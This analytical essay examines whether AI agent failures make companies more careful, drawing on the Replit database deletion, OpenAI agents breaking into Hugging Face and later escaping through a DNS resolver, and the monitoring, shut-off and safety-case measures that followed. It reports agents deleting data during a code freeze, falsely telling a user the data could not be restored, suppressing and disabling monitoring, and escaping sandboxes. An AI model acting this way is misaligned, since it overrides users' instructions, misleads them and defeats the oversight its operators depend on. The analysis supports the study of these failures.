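Disasters can make people stop tolerating warning signs. O'Reilly's *AI’s ‘SolarWinds Moment’ Will Occur; It’s Just a Matter of When* gives the example of Three Mile Island, which led to safety improvements across the nuclear power industry. After Challenger, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint whose O-rings had failed. But it still got used to other warning signs. Pieces of foam kept falling off the fuel tank during launches, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003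 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home because foam had damaged its wing.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it when it deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

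Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. But the agent still had enough access to delete everything, so he could only rely on it to follow his instructions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate the database an agent works on from the one customers use. This is the main fix, and it works even if the agent ignores instructions. Replit also improved its tools for undoing changes and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The automatic separation is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects users who have never heard of Lemkin and would never look for a safer setting, while the planning mode helps only people who choose it.

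Use of Replit doesn't seem to have fallen after the deletion. *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* (Asplund) estimates that the company's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $106 million in July 2025, the month of the deletion, to about $253 million in October. Replit's own figure for September was lower, at just over $150 million, according to Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue*. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that annualized revenue had reached $525 million by April 2026, nearly five times the July level.

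These figures rule out a large loss of paying customers, but they can't show whether customers became more careful, because a company can pay more for an agent while giving it less access. Revenue might also have grown faster without the incident. Lemkin seems to have drawn a fairly narrow lesson. He told Fortune that with hindsight "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data.

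Replit has since given its agents much larger jobs. In November 2026, 16 months after the deletion, Replit (2026) launched Missions, in which a group of agents pursues a goal within a budget and limits that the customer sets. One suggested goal is to win a company's first ten paying business customers, and the agents decide which industries and buyers to try. In Replit's own trial, the agents spent two days and up to $3,000 building a system for monitoring software.

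This could be normalization, or it could be a sensible response to better barriers. A company that has made its agent's mistakes easier to undo has good reason to let it do more. But separate databases don't help when an agent sends a badly judged e-mail to a possible customer, because that can't be undone.

Replit's new safeguards also did not protect people using other companies' agents. Vanlightly reports that a few days after Lemkin's trouble, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out.

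### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

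The pause was partial. Fortune (2026) notes that smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had two reasons for the pause, the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which before July had focused on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch.

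These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since the August changes. The company stopped its most capable models again, and resumed training and testing on 1 October.

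The response was still better than in July. OpenAI says its own monitoring caught the agent, whereas Hugging Face had discovered the earlier attack before OpenAI did. But OpenAI's monitoring may have missed something in September. The research firm Transluce said it found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to that claim when Kahn wrote.

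OpenAI had been rebuilding its research systems since the July break-in, partly to cut its training clusters off from the internet, and it resumed training in October only after further upgrades. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such tests help counter normalization, because a month without incidents is much better evidence of safety when somebody has been trying hard to cause one.

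OpenAI's *Control Room* also described a central shut-off system in November. The company says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that output also stops if the system fails. But someone still has to make that decision, and before the July break-in the on-call staff had seen no need to stop.

OpenAI has also begun work on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to write safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Full safety cases would reverse the burden of proof faced by the engineers Vaughan studied, who had to show on the eve of Challenger's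 launch that flying was unsafe.

### How much of this was voluntary

OpenAI halted the riskiest research almost at once, though no law required it to and no government had yet acted against it. This is the best evidence that the company learned from the failure itself. It also had a selfish reason to stop, since the agents had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters.

Later steps are harder to classify. By 10 August lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). California announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI had already started isolating its riskier research from the internet by mid-August. It publicly described offline training and the shut-off system only after the subpoena, but it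 may have decided on them earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the pressure from lawmakers and California contributed to these steps.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

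California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end in trivial fines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000. *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the company's revenue run rate at $50 billion a year, or about $400,000 every four minutes. The fines would be far larger if a court instead counted every misled customer as a violation, and losing profits or having to change how it trains models would probably hurt OpenAI more. The case has only just begun, so it's too early to tell from it whether lawsuits deter AI companies.

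People inside the industry also asked for restraint. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July open letter urging the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control, and to help pace frontier development.

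Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was preparing Astra for release by 1 September, although it had by then concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Hof (2026) points out in *More agents go rogue* that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day in late September, during OpenAI's second pause. The calls for a slowdown may still have been sincere, because in a race between two firms, neither wants to be careful alone, even though each would earn more if both were careful.

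### What has lasted

One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, but the controls have so far lasted longer. Four months after the break-in, OpenAI was still training its frontier models without live internet access and had tightened its restrictions since August.

*AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) argues that companies now mostly supervise their AI without a law requiring it, because one big example was enough to make them afraid of the trouble an unsupervised system could cause. There was one big incident in July and there have been none since.

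Many of the further incidents reported in August and September were older events, so the reports contradict this less than they seem to. OpenAI disclosed dozens more cases after July, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, but until the September escape it had reported none that took place after 20 July. Disclosures can surge because companies have started looking for incidents, as Anthropic did.

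Incidents can take a long time to surface. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months, so a quiet autumn is only moderate evidence that companies have the problem under control. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents. It also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. OpenAI concedes that several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay contained.

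Hof pessimistically argues that nobody was prepared despite ample warning, and that development continued while more cases came to light. Hof is right about the pace of releases but underrates how much changed inside OpenAI. If the company had normalized such failures, it would have dismissed the September escape, which did little known harm. Instead, it stopped its best models.

Caution will be harder to maintain after a long period without trouble. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the models is expensive, and it will look wasteful if it finds nothing for a year while a rival spends the same money on training.

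### Companies that use agents, and hobbyists

The available figures on businesses mostly measure what they buy, not what they allow agents to do. Cognition (2026), which makes the programming agent Devin, announced on 25 September that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $81 billion after its own incidents became public, though the company warned of slower growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in November. Customers may have been punishing OpenAI for the larger failure, but they could equally have preferred Anthropic's products or prices. Pritchard also notes that the two companies count revenue differently.

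Businesses may also be buying more protection. Hof lists half a dozen security companies that announced agent controls or raised money for them within about ten days in September. The controls include a kill switch and a tool for reversing an agent's mistakes. These announcements show that sellers and investors expect demand, but not how many customers have installed the controls. Better evidence than announcements or revenue figures would come from asking the same businesses, before and after July, which actions their agents can take without approval.

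However, at least one default became more permissive. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it contains its own models. The same day, it switched its Dots agents from opt-in to opt-out for organisations. The two decisions could both be reasonable, since Dots have tighter limits than a research model in training. But OpenAI had made it easier for customers to use agents with less caution, even as it became more careful with its own.

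The evidence on hobbyists is thinner. Ma and colleagues' study of OpenClaw users on Reddit ends in April 2026, and Anthropic's data on Claude Code also predate the break-in, so neither can show how users reacted to it. When the Reddit users reacted to failures of their own, they usually changed the model and left the access as it was. OpenClaw's August release, six months after MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, still had the sandbox off by default. A hobbyist might reasonably think that a break-in by hundreds of OpenAI's research agents has no bearing on one assistant that sorts e-mail.

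### When a failure deters

A failure is most likely to make people careful if its cause is clear and whoever is responsible can be identified and suffers the consequences. In Replit's case, the agent's maker matters more than its user because Replit controlled the missing safeguard.

| | Clear cause | Identifiable owner or maker | Cost to that party | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Agent could reach live data | Yes | Refund and bad publicity | Separate databases by default |
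| Hugging Face break-in | Weak isolation, though people dispute the model's part | Yes | Delayed training, investigations, a lawsuit | Offline training, wider monitoring, faster shut-off |
| MJ Rathbun's attack | Disputed | No | Almost none | Owner retired one agent when asked |

Three cases can't establish a rule, and Replit and OpenAI also had far more staff to make repairs than a hobbyist does. But each condition plausibly has some effect. When the cause is unclear, people can blame whatever is easiest to replace, as OpenClaw users did when they swapped models. When nobody can find the owner, a court or an angry customer has nobody to act against. And when the harm falls on an outsider such as Shambaugh, the owner can treat the episode as a failed experiment.

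A strong deterrent makes an owner try harder to prevent failures, but the owner may still fail. After July, OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent another escape and spent heavily to do it, yet it overlooked the DNS resolver. The worm that Morris released in 1988 also crashed thousands of computers, though he did not want it to.

Legal consequences can also make failures harder to learn from. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and California has since used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit. A company that sees this may record or publish less. California has partly countered that incentive by accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety, which makes silence legally risky too. That risk depends on investigators being able to demand a company's records, but for an agent on a home computer, the only records may be those its owner chose to keep.
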